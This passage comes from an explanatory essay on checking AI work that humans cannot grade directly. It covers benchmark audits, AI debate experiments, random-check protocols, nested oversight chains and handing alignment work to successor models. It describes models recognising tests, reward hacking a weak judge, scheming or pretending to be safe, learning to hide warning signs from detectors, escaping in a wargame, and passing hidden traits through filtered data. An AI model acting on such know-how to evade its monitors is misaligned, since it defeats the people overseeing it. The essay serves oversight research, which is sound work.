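3. **Check the questions that the best models fail, and those where they agree on an answer that differs from the key.** This is a quick way to find errors, but do not use it to estimate how common they are. OpenAI's 59.4% came from tasks that o3 had struggled with and does not apply to the whole benchmark.
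4. **Work out the highest honest score.** With 5% of the keys wrong, it is about 95%. Treat a higher score as a reason to look for memorised answers, and do not rank models by differences smaller than the share of wrong keys.
5. **Look for memorised answers.** Give the model part of a question and see whether it can supply the rest. Then write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If the model does much worse on those, its original score is too high. Keep the new questions private. Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its main index on tests with private questions or answers.
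6. **Find out whether the model recognises the test.** Search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, and compare its behaviour in cases with and without them. Mix test cases with records of real use, and see whether the model can tell them apart. If it can, treat good behaviour in the test as weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.
7. **Measure the automated judge on this model's answers.** Have people grade a random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. If it contains fewer than about 100 wrong answers, grade more. Calculate the two rates and correct the score. Repeat the measurement with a judge from another developer, and have people examine some of the answers that both judges passed.
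8. **Report a range and set a date for the next audit.** Combine the uncertainty from the keys, the judge and the number of questions. Repeat the audit when a stronger model arrives, because it may find new faults in the keys, recognise more of the test cases and make mistakes that the judge misses.

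## Helping a weaker judge check a stronger AI

When no available person can grade a model's answers unaided, the only thing able to help the judge may be another AI model or a second copy of the one being tested. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight.

### When is checking easier than producing?

Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone given the answer, 83 and 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. For a number several hundred digits long, the search may take a network of computers years, while the multiplication still takes a fraction of a second. The judge doesn't need to trust the source, because wrong factors won't give the right product, however clever the source is.

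Now suppose an AI model writes a 300-page report advising a city to build a tidal barrier instead of raising its river walls. The advice depends on forecasts of rainfall, costs and population, and the report may have left out better options. The city's engineers would have to redo much of the analysis to be confident in the advice, and nobody will see the outcome for decades.

Checking an answer can be harder than producing one. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) cites research in which language models often failed to show that a subtly faulty program was wrong, even when they could write a correct one from scratch.

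### Splitting, criticism and debate

One way to help the judge is to split a question until the judge can settle a piece of it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a company's software. One AI writes the change, and a second objects that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step. The second disputes one step, which calls a library of ready-made code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. A person can look up the version number and decide which AI is right without reading the rest of the change.

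Without an opponent to choose the disputed step, people would have to check every step. If they judged each of 100 steps correctly 99% of the time (an invented figure), they would get all 100 right only 37% of the time. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their judgments of individual steps varied widely and their combined verdict was unreliable. An argument can also mislead even when each of its steps is true. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano therefore let debaters dispute both whether each step is true and whether the steps support the conclusion.

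A critique by an AI model saves the judge from searching for the fault. If the critic supplies an input that makes a program fail, the judge can run the program on that input to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises earlier work in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics also invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise.

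In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI models argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides who wins. If developers reward the winner, and if lying is harder than refuting a lie, the best strategy is to tell the truth. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's work by how many bits of the transcript she must inspect, and finds that a well-designed debate requires very few. But Goldman's warning about polished experts applies here too, since a debater might win by being more persuasive.

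### Judges who had not read the story

The first encouraging experiments gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and defended different answers to a hard question about it. They could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

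Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after questioning one adviser, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the mistakes after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a better debater might have found. In 52% of the mistakes with a single adviser, the adviser had obscured the evidence, and a better adviser would presumably obscure it more. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate had no advantage over a single adviser.

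*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions and had more success with AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help. The figures for AI judges were 76%, 54% and 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy, while making a single adviser more persuasive lowered it.

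These judges lacked only access to the story, and Khan and colleagues describe their AI judges as "otherwise as capable" as the debaters. A debater could close much of the gap by quoting the right sentence. Quotation would do little for a judge who can read the whole argument but cannot follow it, as will be the case for people judging a superhuman AI. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrank when judges could see the text, so some of the gain probably came from finding evidence rather than from better judgment.

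*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, came closer to testing a real capability gap. It tested weaker AI judges on mathematics, programming, logic and images as well as hidden texts. When nothing was hidden, judges were not consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered alone. The study also tested an adviser that could choose which answer to defend. According to Recchia and colleagues, debate was no more accurate overall than this adviser, but it helped judges when the adviser was wrong.

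### Judges who know less or can do less

A judge is useful only if she is right more often than someone who accepts every answer the AI gives. This is easy when the AI is wrong half the time, because accepting every answer is then no better than tossing a coin. It is harder with real models, which are usually right.

Recchia and colleagues tested this with 192 people, who answered two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew that the AI model was right most of the time. They scored 55% on their own and 71% after questioning the model. They would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answer every time. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They were not significantly more accurate overall than the other half, but they did better on the questions that the model got wrong.

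In a second study, 106 freelancers saw an AI answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online. They scored 74%, or 73% if they also had an AI-written list of points to look up. The AI answers were right 75% of the time, and ten people without AI help scored 73%. Research made the freelancers more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, since people who found support for any part of an answer seem to have trusted all of it.

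They also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants probably used their own answer when they knew it and the model's when they did not. That advantage disappears once the model knows everything they know.

Debate looks somewhat better than this, but the effect on people is modest. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked non-experts about subjects such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Roughly half started with true general beliefs and half with false ones. The debaters had no text that was hidden from the judges. After judges read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Among judges who had a single adviser instead, it went from 51% to 49%. With fewer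 than 100 people in each group, the final difference of nine points could easily be chance. The debate group also started lower, which left it more room to improve. Majority votes by several judges, weighted by their confidence, reached 65%, and discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy.

| Study | Judges | What they lacked | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
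| Michael and colleagues | People | The story | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | The story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | The story | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Knowledge of the subject | 51% before the adviser, 41% before the debate | 49% | 58% |

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged claims more accurately with debate than with a single adviser. When judges with mainstream views stayed wrong, the adviser raised their confidence about twice as much as the debate did.

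AI judges make it easier to study a gap in ability. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, from 72% to 48%. Elasky and colleagues paired five judges with more capable models on programming tasks and logic puzzles. In one pair, the stronger model could solve 62.5% of the puzzles and its judge could solve 12.5%. The judge saw the whole task, the proposed answer and a critic's opinion of it.

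The critic helped in three of the five pairs. In those pairs, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers than with a single adviser, and about as many right ones, so their ability to tell right answers from wrong improved by about that much. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. One critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Anyone planning to use a critic can test in advance, on questions with known answers, whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and whether the judge checks the critic's opinion.

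A judge's task is also harder when a developer trains a model on her verdicts, because the model can learn which mistakes she misses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI as the judge. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%. But the critic needed a word limit. In early runs without one, it wrote increasingly long critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length.

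The most direct evidence about superhuman sources comes from the experiments by Recchia, Carro, Elasky and their colleagues, the 2026 training experiment, and parts of the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues. Even so, the researchers could score every question because people already knew the answer or a computer could check it.

### Random checks

Debate depends on an honest opponent of roughly equal ability. An interactive proof, an idea from 1980s computer science, can work with a single untrusted source. The judge asks questions the source cannot predict, each with a known chance of exposing a false claim.

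Suppose a model gives C as the product of two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Ordinary multiplication would take a billion steps. The judge can instead pick a random list, r, of 1,000 zeros and ones. She multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C times r. The two always match if C is correct, and they differ at least half the time if even one entry in C is wrong. Each check takes about three million steps.

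A false product survives ten such checks with probability at most

(1/2)^10 = 1/1,024,

or about 1 in 1,000. This limit would hold against a source of any ability, because the judge picks r after the source has committed itself to C. The false-pass rate of most other links in a chain is likely to rise with the capability gap.

But people make mistakes when checking, and Zhang and colleagues include this in their calculations. In their protocol, a claim fails as soon as it fails one check. The table assumes, using invented figures, that each check misses half of false claims and that the judge misreads 2% of results at random.

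| Checks | Chance that a false claim passes | Chance that a true claim passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 98% |
| 5 | 3% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 82% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 67% |

More checks therefore catch more false claims but also reject more true ones. Tired judges make more mistakes, which also limits how long a review can be. Zhang and colleagues prove that several small checks can still meet targets for both kinds of error when one large check with the same total effort cannot, if splitting the work makes each check sufficiently easier. They have not yet tested this on people. In simulations where one AI model questioned another, the answers that passed without revision were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others.

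It is hard to find checks with a known chance of exposing an error. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference organiser checking that a schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule must meet 1,000 requirements and breaks one, a randomly chosen check will find the conflict one time in 1,000, and ten checks will find it about 1% of the time. By contrast, a single wrong entry in a table multiplication shows up in half of all possible checks.

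Random checks also work when a conclusion can be false only if many of its parts are false. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) calls such a conclusion robust and proves that a single AI can then convince a judge who looks at only a few parts. It cites a proof by other researchers that no such method works for every problem. Somebody still has to check every part when the answer depends on all of them being right.

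A judge can also rewind an AI model, which is impossible with a human witness. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) proposes saving the model's state, asking a question, then restoring the saved state and asking a different question. The model can't adjust its second answer to fit the first because it has no record of the first. This reduces the work needed to check robust conclusions, but so far the method has had only a preliminary test on a simple image task.

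### Flaws that neither side can find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem in debates between people about physics. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could say where the error was. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

They illustrated it with a very large number that is known not to be prime. Such a number must have a prime factor no greater than its square root. In a slightly modified version of their example, the dishonest debater denies this, divides the possible factors into two ranges, and claims that neither range contains one. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but cannot say which without finding a factor. If the dishonest debater keeps dividing each range in two, there are more than a million ranges after 20 rounds, and a judge who checks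 one at random will almost certainly find nothing wrong with it.

A judge might suspect that argument, since the honest debater can offer a shorter proof that the number is not prime. In the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano could see no easy way to tell dishonest arguments from honest ones. The dishonest debater would choose a relevant statement that sounded reasonable and had about an even chance of being true even if his answer was wrong. He would argue that the statement supported his answer, then defend it with more statements of the same kind. Honest arguments were long too. Two had about 30 steps each before they were half complete, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step for the honest side to win.

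The honest debater can only say that there is probably a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument, so the judge can't simply believe whoever raises the doubt.

### Replies to the problem

One reply is to make the debaters write out every step in a form people can check, so that they can't hide a flaw. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this human-readable version may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

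Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different set of rules, called prover–estimator debate:

1. The prover makes a claim and divides it into smaller ones.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

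The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. A reviewer who suspects a program has a bug somewhere can give low probabilities to the claims that its parts work. If the programmer doesn't know where the bug is either, she can't reliably show that any of these probabilities is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average with about as much computation as the prover uses. The July 2026 version of their paper corrected an error in the main theorem.

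These rules also reject some sound arguments. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not overturn the conclusion. Long chains of deductions in which every step is essential usually fail this test, though a computer can check some of them if they are written as formal proofs.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the rules and strengthens the guarantee. Suppose an AI says that most of the 99 papers on a question support its conclusion, and names 66 that do. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 are misdescribed. An opponent who doesn't know which ones are misdescribed can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one in four chance of exposing a false statement. If the AI names only 50 supporting papers,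 a single mistake would overturn the majority. The opponent can then object that the argument is too sensitive, and the AI loses.

If each paper's claim needs a similar argument of its own, and so do the claims below it, the chance of reaching a false statement is at least (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. About 190 repetitions would catch a false conclusion 95% of the time, whereas checking everything would mean examining 99³ claims, or nearly a million. Li and colleagues prove that this works on each question, not only on average. They also prove that no other method can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, using people's answers without knowing how they reach them.

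All these theorems assume that the person at the end judges correctly. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting mistakes a judge makes consistently, and that a more varied jury might reduce this risk. Nobody knows how many practical questions have stable arguments.

### Checking the barrier report

The city could ask the AI model to list the findings that support its advice and to state how many could be wrong before the advice would change. Suppose there are 1,000 findings, and the engineers agree that the advice holds unless at least 5% of them are wrong (again, invented figures). If at least 5% are wrong, checking 59 findings at random has at least a 95% chance of finding an error.

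The engineers should not reject the report at the first error, though. If only 1% of the findings were wrong, which is harmless by their own standard, they would find at least one error in 59 checks 45% of the time. They would do better to make 200 checks and count the errors. They should expect about 10 if 5% of the findings are wrong, and about 2 if 1% are.

The engineers should choose which findings to check and compare them with records that the model did not supply. Some of them should form their own view before reading the report, to reduce confirmation bias. A second model could look for options that the report left out, and the engineers could then assess each one.

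These checks would expose careless or invented evidence, but they would not show whether 5% was the right threshold or whether the report relies too heavily on the forecasts. If the engineers cannot judge those points even with a critic's help, the city is still relying on the model's judgment.

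## How many AI links a chain can bear

When a model is too capable for people to judge its work even with a critic's help, its developer could put other models in between. People would check a model only slightly more capable than themselves. Once they trusted that model, it would check a slightly more capable one, and so on up to the model they want to use. Researchers call this nested scalable oversight, or bootstrapping. Each extra model narrows the capability gap at every link but adds another link that can fail.

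In nested oversight, each judge tests the next model directly. If judges only relayed the previous verdict, they would add no information, as *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves for stacked judges.

### Trading a wide gap for more links

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat each step of oversight as a game between a judge and an opponent that tries to get past it. They rate the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the opponent's rating is d points higher than the judge's, the judge wins with probability

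1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

A judge therefore wins half its games against an equal opponent, and 1 in 11 against an opponent rated 400 points higher.

Each model has a general rating for its overall ability, one rating as a judge and another as an opponent. Some tasks are easier for the judge than for an equally able party trying to mislead it. The difference between the two ratings is then the overseer's advantage. Suppose that each extra point of general ability adds one point to both ratings, so the advantage stays constant as models improve. If a chain crosses a capability gap of D points in n equal steps, and the overseer's advantage is A, the chance that every step succeeds is

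[1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]^n.

Unlike the witnesses in Laplace's formula, each of these links becomes more reliable as more are added, because it has a smaller gap to cross. The table gives the results for an 800-point gap.

| Steps | No advantage | 400-point advantage | 800-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% | 88% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 33% | 88% |
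| 8 | 0.03% | 27% | 87% |

With no advantage, one step is best, although it succeeds only 1% of the time. A 400-point advantage makes four steps best, and an 800-point advantage makes five best by a very small margin.

Splitting one step into two can improve the chain's chances only if the judge has an advantage. Suppose it has none, and the odds against it in a single step are x² to 1, so it wins with probability 1/(1 + x²). Halving the gap reduces the odds to x to 1 in each step, but the chain must win both, which has probability 1/(1 + x)², or 1/(1 + 2x + x²). This is always lower because of the extra 2x. In the table, x is 10, so the probability is 1/101 with one step and 1/121 with two. With a 400-point advantage, two steps are better than one once the gap exceeds about 280 points.

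Engels and colleagues prove that one step is always best when the task favours neither side or strongly favours the opponent. More steps therefore help only when the task favours the judge and the gap is wide enough to be worth dividing. When the judge's advantage is very large, the best number of steps approaches one for every 174 points of the gap.

Choosing the right number of steps cannot make up for an unfavourable task. With a 400-point advantage, no number of steps gets the success rate above about 33%. Doubling the advantage raises it to 88%, so a developer may gain more from finding a task that is easier to judge than from adding another model.

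Even 88% is low for a process that developers would repeat. Engels and colleagues suggest calculating how long control would last if every failure were permanent. With an 88% chance of success each time, the chance of no failures would fall below half after six repetitions.

### Estimates from four games

Engels and colleagues had up to 14 language models play four games against one another, each model playing both roles. They fitted lines to the ratings and estimated how often nested oversight would succeed across a 400-point rating gap with the best number of steps.

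| Game | What the judge has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game | Work out which player is the hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Code review | Decide whether a program contains a hidden flaw | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Prevent a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The debate figure is much higher than the others, but it is close to chance, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. In the other games, random play almost never wins.

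More encouragingly, judges' ratings rose more with general ability than opponents' ratings did, except in code review. In debate and the wargame, more capable models were better judges but hardly better opponents. In Mafia, they were better in both roles, but judges gained more. Opponents gained more in code review, mainly because more capable models more often produced a hidden flaw that worked. Their working flaws were no harder to detect than those of less capable models.

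These estimates depend heavily on extending the lines beyond the data. The models' general ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots' answers. They ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, so the widest gap in the experiment was 274 points, not 400. In code review, even the strongest opponents won only about half of their games against the weakest judges, and the 10% estimate assumes that opponents would keep gaining at the same rate. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and today's models might play quite differently.

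Engels and colleagues acknowledge that Chatbot Arena ratings are an imperfect measure of ability, that the games are simplified, and that the opponents misbehaved only because the researchers told them to. The most serious limitation is that the researchers measured single steps and multiplied the results as if the steps were independent. In a real chain, the steps might affect one another, making errors compound or partly cancel out.

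Dependence between the steps could change the result greatly. In the four-step chain with a 400-point advantage, each step succeeds 76% of the time, so all four would succeed 33% of the time if the steps were independent. That figure could be as high as 76% if failures tended to occur in the same chains, or as low as 4% if they rarely did. Measuring each step more precisely would not narrow this range much.

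The calculation also assumes that once a judge has won, the model it was checking can be trusted to judge the next one. But catching a model's misbehaviour doesn't make it trustworthy. The developer still has to train it to behave well, and then check whether the training worked.

### Training a stronger model on a weaker one's answers

A weaker model can also help train its successor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had small models label examples, then trained larger models from the GPT-4 family on those labels. They hoped the larger model would learn what the task was without learning the smaller one's mistakes. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

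(student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score).

The ceiling is the student's score after training on correct labels. For example, if the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. But when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. That task is the closest of the three to real oversight, because developers use such predictions to train chatbots. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the gap was small and almost nothing with the weakest supervisors.

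Burns and colleagues therefore tried a chain on the chess puzzles, with two intermediate models between the first supervisor and the final student. Students trained in a single step had levelled off in accuracy as the gap grew, but students trained through the chain kept improving. In preliminary experiments, chains helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all with predicting preferences. This makes sense, because wider gaps had reduced the share recovered only in chess. They concluded that "naive bootstrapping alone will not be enough" for models much smarter than their supervisors.

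The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, though larger students copied fewer. One change to the training encouraged students to stay confident when they disagreed with a label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the typical share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

A more recent experiment suggests that filtering out bad labels at each step makes chains work better. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a teacher's internal activity whether the teacher's answer was right. They kept only the answers that the network rated most likely to be right. Their chain started with a model of 0.6 billion parameters that solved 6.9% of chess puzzles. Each student then taught a larger one, up to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how many puzzles the final model solved.

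| Teacher's answers | One step from the weakest teacher | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.1% | 39.1% |
| Filtered | 44.1% | 48.2% |

The chain added one percentage point without the filter and four with it. Both filtered versions did better than training on the same number of official solutions, which gave 40.0%. Most of the benefit came from the selection of puzzles, and the filter tended to keep easier ones. Some of the teacher's "wrong" moves were also better than the official solution.

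The filter needs examples with known answers, and it became less reliable on a different kind of task. The experiment also tested only weak teachers, not deceptive ones, which might learn to produce wrong answers that pass the filter.

### Handing over to successors

Joshua Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025) argues that safety researchers should aim to replace themselves with trustworthy AI systems, which would then make more capable systems safe. Clymer imagines an AI that faithfully simulates a top researcher working for three months. This AI builds and checks one that simulates six months of work, which builds one that simulates twelve months, and so on. Seven doublings would take the chain from three months to 32 years. If each handover had an independent 95% chance of success (an invented figure), the chance that all seven succeed would be about 70%.

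Clymer uses this method to illustrate the claim that each successor would face only slightly unfamiliar work, and does not expect developers to use it exactly. Because the work would change so little, a sudden change for the worse in a successor's behaviour would most likely mean that it had been pretending to be safe, so its predecessor could concentrate on detecting pretence. Clymer compares the process to nudging a ball in a bowl. The ball returns to the centre after a small nudge, and errors need not accumulate if each change is small and the models correct the damage before the next one.

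In the discussion that followed, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of plans to have AI make AI safe, compared the plan to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, and so on up to 140. Clymer replied that the first people in the chain would rely on each generation of AI to want a trustworthy successor and to know how to build one. Those people would not control the last systems, which would be able to disobey them.

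This answer makes the first model extremely important, and Yudkowsky's main objection is about it. If people can't tell good safety arguments from bad ones, rewarding the arguments they like will produce a model that exploits their mistakes. Clymer agreed that such training would not work. The alternative is to train early models mostly on tasks with checkable answers and hope their good judgment carries over to questions nobody can check.

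Another participant asked what a developer should do after catching a model planning to deceive. Training the model until the warning signs disappear may only teach it to hide them. Someone suggested never training against certain detectors and using them only to choose between training methods. This should delay the problem, but a developer who kept trying methods until one passed would eventually find one that fooled the detector.

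Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar case for handing over to AIs in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published by the AI safety research group Redwood Research. Deferring here means letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions. The hope is that the first systems are good enough to make the next ones better aligned and wiser, a condition Greenblatt calls the "Basin of Good Deference". Greenblatt argues that developers should hand over to systems only slightly above the minimum ability needed, because more capable systems are harder to check and more likely to be hiding bad intentions.

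Greenblatt tentatively puts the chance of success above 90%, given a good start and about a month's lead over rival projects and other outside dangers. But for most of the essay, Greenblatt assumes that developers have separately ruled out scheming, where a system secretly works against them. Greenblatt also acknowledges that the basin may not exist or may be very hard to reach. The 90% figure therefore leaves out much of the difficulty and isn't directly comparable to the figures from the games.

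Clymer and Greenblatt both expect the steps to depend on one another in a helpful way, because a good generation would repair the flaws it inherited. In an invented example, the first generation has one unit of error and each later generation adds one of its own. If each generation also repairs 30% of the error it inherits, the total levels off at about 3.3 units, however long the chain. If inherited error instead grows by 10% at each handover, the total passes 18 units after ten handovers.

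### Errors that no generation notices

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a chain could fail even if none of the models is scheming. In the plan it examines, Agent 0 helps to show that Agent 1 is safe, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on. Each assessment has to show that the next agent is not scheming and that people will be able to assess its research.

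Nobody can directly measure whether an advanced model would misbehave if it had the chance to do serious harm, so researchers have to judge from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or signs inside the model. If people consistently make mistakes in these judgments, models trained on their approval will learn the same mistakes. The remaining errors will tend to be ones that human reviewers miss, because training will have removed many of the errors they catch.

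Shared errors are a further risk. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes ten papers, each giving evidence that the agent's successor is safe, but all relying on the same mistaken theory of how models behave. The same agent may also help decide how much the papers prove.

Most sciences correct such mistakes through later experiments or practical failures, but a false claim of safety may be discovered too late. Bowkis and colleagues do not say how likely this is, but their argument shows that a series of handovers without visible problems would be weak evidence of safety, because a series with undetected errors would look the same.

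The objection has less force when a successor's work can be checked by experiment or formal proof. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is most optimistic about automating such research and would use its results to help automate the rest. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents, built with Claude Opus 4.8, that try to fix known problems such as deception and excessive agreement with users. Each fix is judged on benchmarks chosen in advance. The best of the agents' methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop one but no chance to refine it after testing. This shows that models can do some of the work well, but a chain would also need them to decide which problems to test for.

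### Do flaws fade or grow?

Experiments have begun to measure how traits pass from one generation of models to the next. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a harmless trait, a preference for owls. They trained a copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to name the owl whenever asked to choose an animal. They then had this model continue lists of numbers and filtered out any output that contained words. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining numbers and repeated the process for ten generations.

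The first model named owls in all its answers. The next generation, trained only on numbers, named them in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model never named owls in 300 attempts. Filtering out every visible mention of a trait may therefore not stop it from passing down the chain.

Behavioural tests could also miss the trait if they were run only without the standard instructions that had accompanied every stage of training. When Vo and colleagues removed those instructions, the tenth generation never mentioned owls. But on all 20 test questions, its internal activity still shifted in the same direction as that of the owl-loving models. Detecting this shift required comparing it with models known to have the trait, which an evaluator looking for an unknown flaw would not have.

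The experiment followed three chains and covered only one trait and one base model. The researchers chose two of the chains because the first models in them produced many usable lists. Transfer through numbers seems to depend on the teacher and student sharing a base model, so it might not occur between successors built from scratch.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether traits grow stronger when each model trains on its predecessor's output. They studied seven traits, including flattery, contempt for humanity and a tendency to give harmful advice, over up to 20 rounds. When each round started again from the original model, the traits mostly faded or stayed about the same. In one set of 270 trials with written documents, a trait grew substantially in only 12, and growth usually made the model less coherent.

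The results were worse when the same model kept training across rounds and learned to prefer its own recent answers to the original model's. Some traits then grew reliably, and in some runs they became extreme. Starting each round from the original model mostly prevented this. Developers who continually update one model therefore have more reason to worry about growing flaws than those who start each generation afresh.

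A model can pass on a flaw even if it only grades its successor. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a misaligned teacher scored the student's own text, and the student still became misaligned. A flawed judge could therefore make the next model worse while appearing only to check it.

These experiments tested whether models inherit a planted trait, and no generation of models tried to find or repair it. The results support the worry that flaws persist, but don't yet show whether capable models could remove them.

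### Deciding whether to add a link

A developer can apply the basic trade-off without Elo ratings. If one large step succeeds with probability p, replacing it with n smaller independent steps is worthwhile only if each succeeds with probability greater than the nth root of p. Suppose the large step succeeds 70% of the time. Two smaller steps would each have to succeed more than about 84% of the time, and four steps would each have to succeed more than about 91% of the time.

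Small differences between high success rates are hard to measure. If a smaller step succeeds in 95 of 100 trials, its true rate could easily be from 89% to 98%. A chain of four such steps would succeed between 62% and 91% of the time, so the developer could not be sure that the chain was better than the single step. With 475 successes in 500 trials, the chain's range would narrow to about 74% to 87%, and the chain would be the better choice if the steps were independent.

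To test that assumption, the developer has to run whole chains. One way is to plant a known flaw in the first model, then check whether any later judge reports it and whether the last model still has it. Some chains should contain no flaw, to measure how often the judges raise false alarms, and the judges should not know which chains contain one. The developer should compare the result with the product of the single-step rates. If whole chains fail more often than the product predicts, the errors are compounding, and the developer should use the whole-chain rate to decide how many links to keep.

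## Choosing where the chain is anchored

Every chain must end in an anchor. The anchor can be a decision, as when a browser accepts a root certificate because the browser's maker put it on a list. A stronger anchor is an outcome that would be different if the claim were false. The anchor should also be close to the person relying on it, because each link that relays it weakens its influence.

| Anchor | What it can support | Who can check it | How it fails |
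|---|---|---|---|
| A visible outcome | That a prediction, repair or cure worked | Anyone who is there | It comes too late, or has another cause |
| A track record | That a source is reliable on similar questions | Anyone with the full list of answers and outcomes | Luck, too few cases, new kinds of question |
| A proof checker | That an exactly stated theorem follows from the axioms | Anyone with a large enough computer | The formal statement is wrong, or the checker has a bug |
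| A repeated experiment | That an effect occurs under stated conditions | A second team | Unpublished failures, shared errors, changed conditions |
| One's own considered judgment | Values and taste | Each person alone | Bad judgment leads to bad advisers |

### Outcomes anyone can see

Goldman gives the example of an eclipse in 2130, which only a specialist can predict but anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see. He points out that repairs and cures work the same way. Someone with no training can't say what will fix a broken air conditioner, but can watch a technician fix it. The machine or patient should also recover faster than it would have without treatment, because a doctor whose patients all have colds will appear to cure every one.

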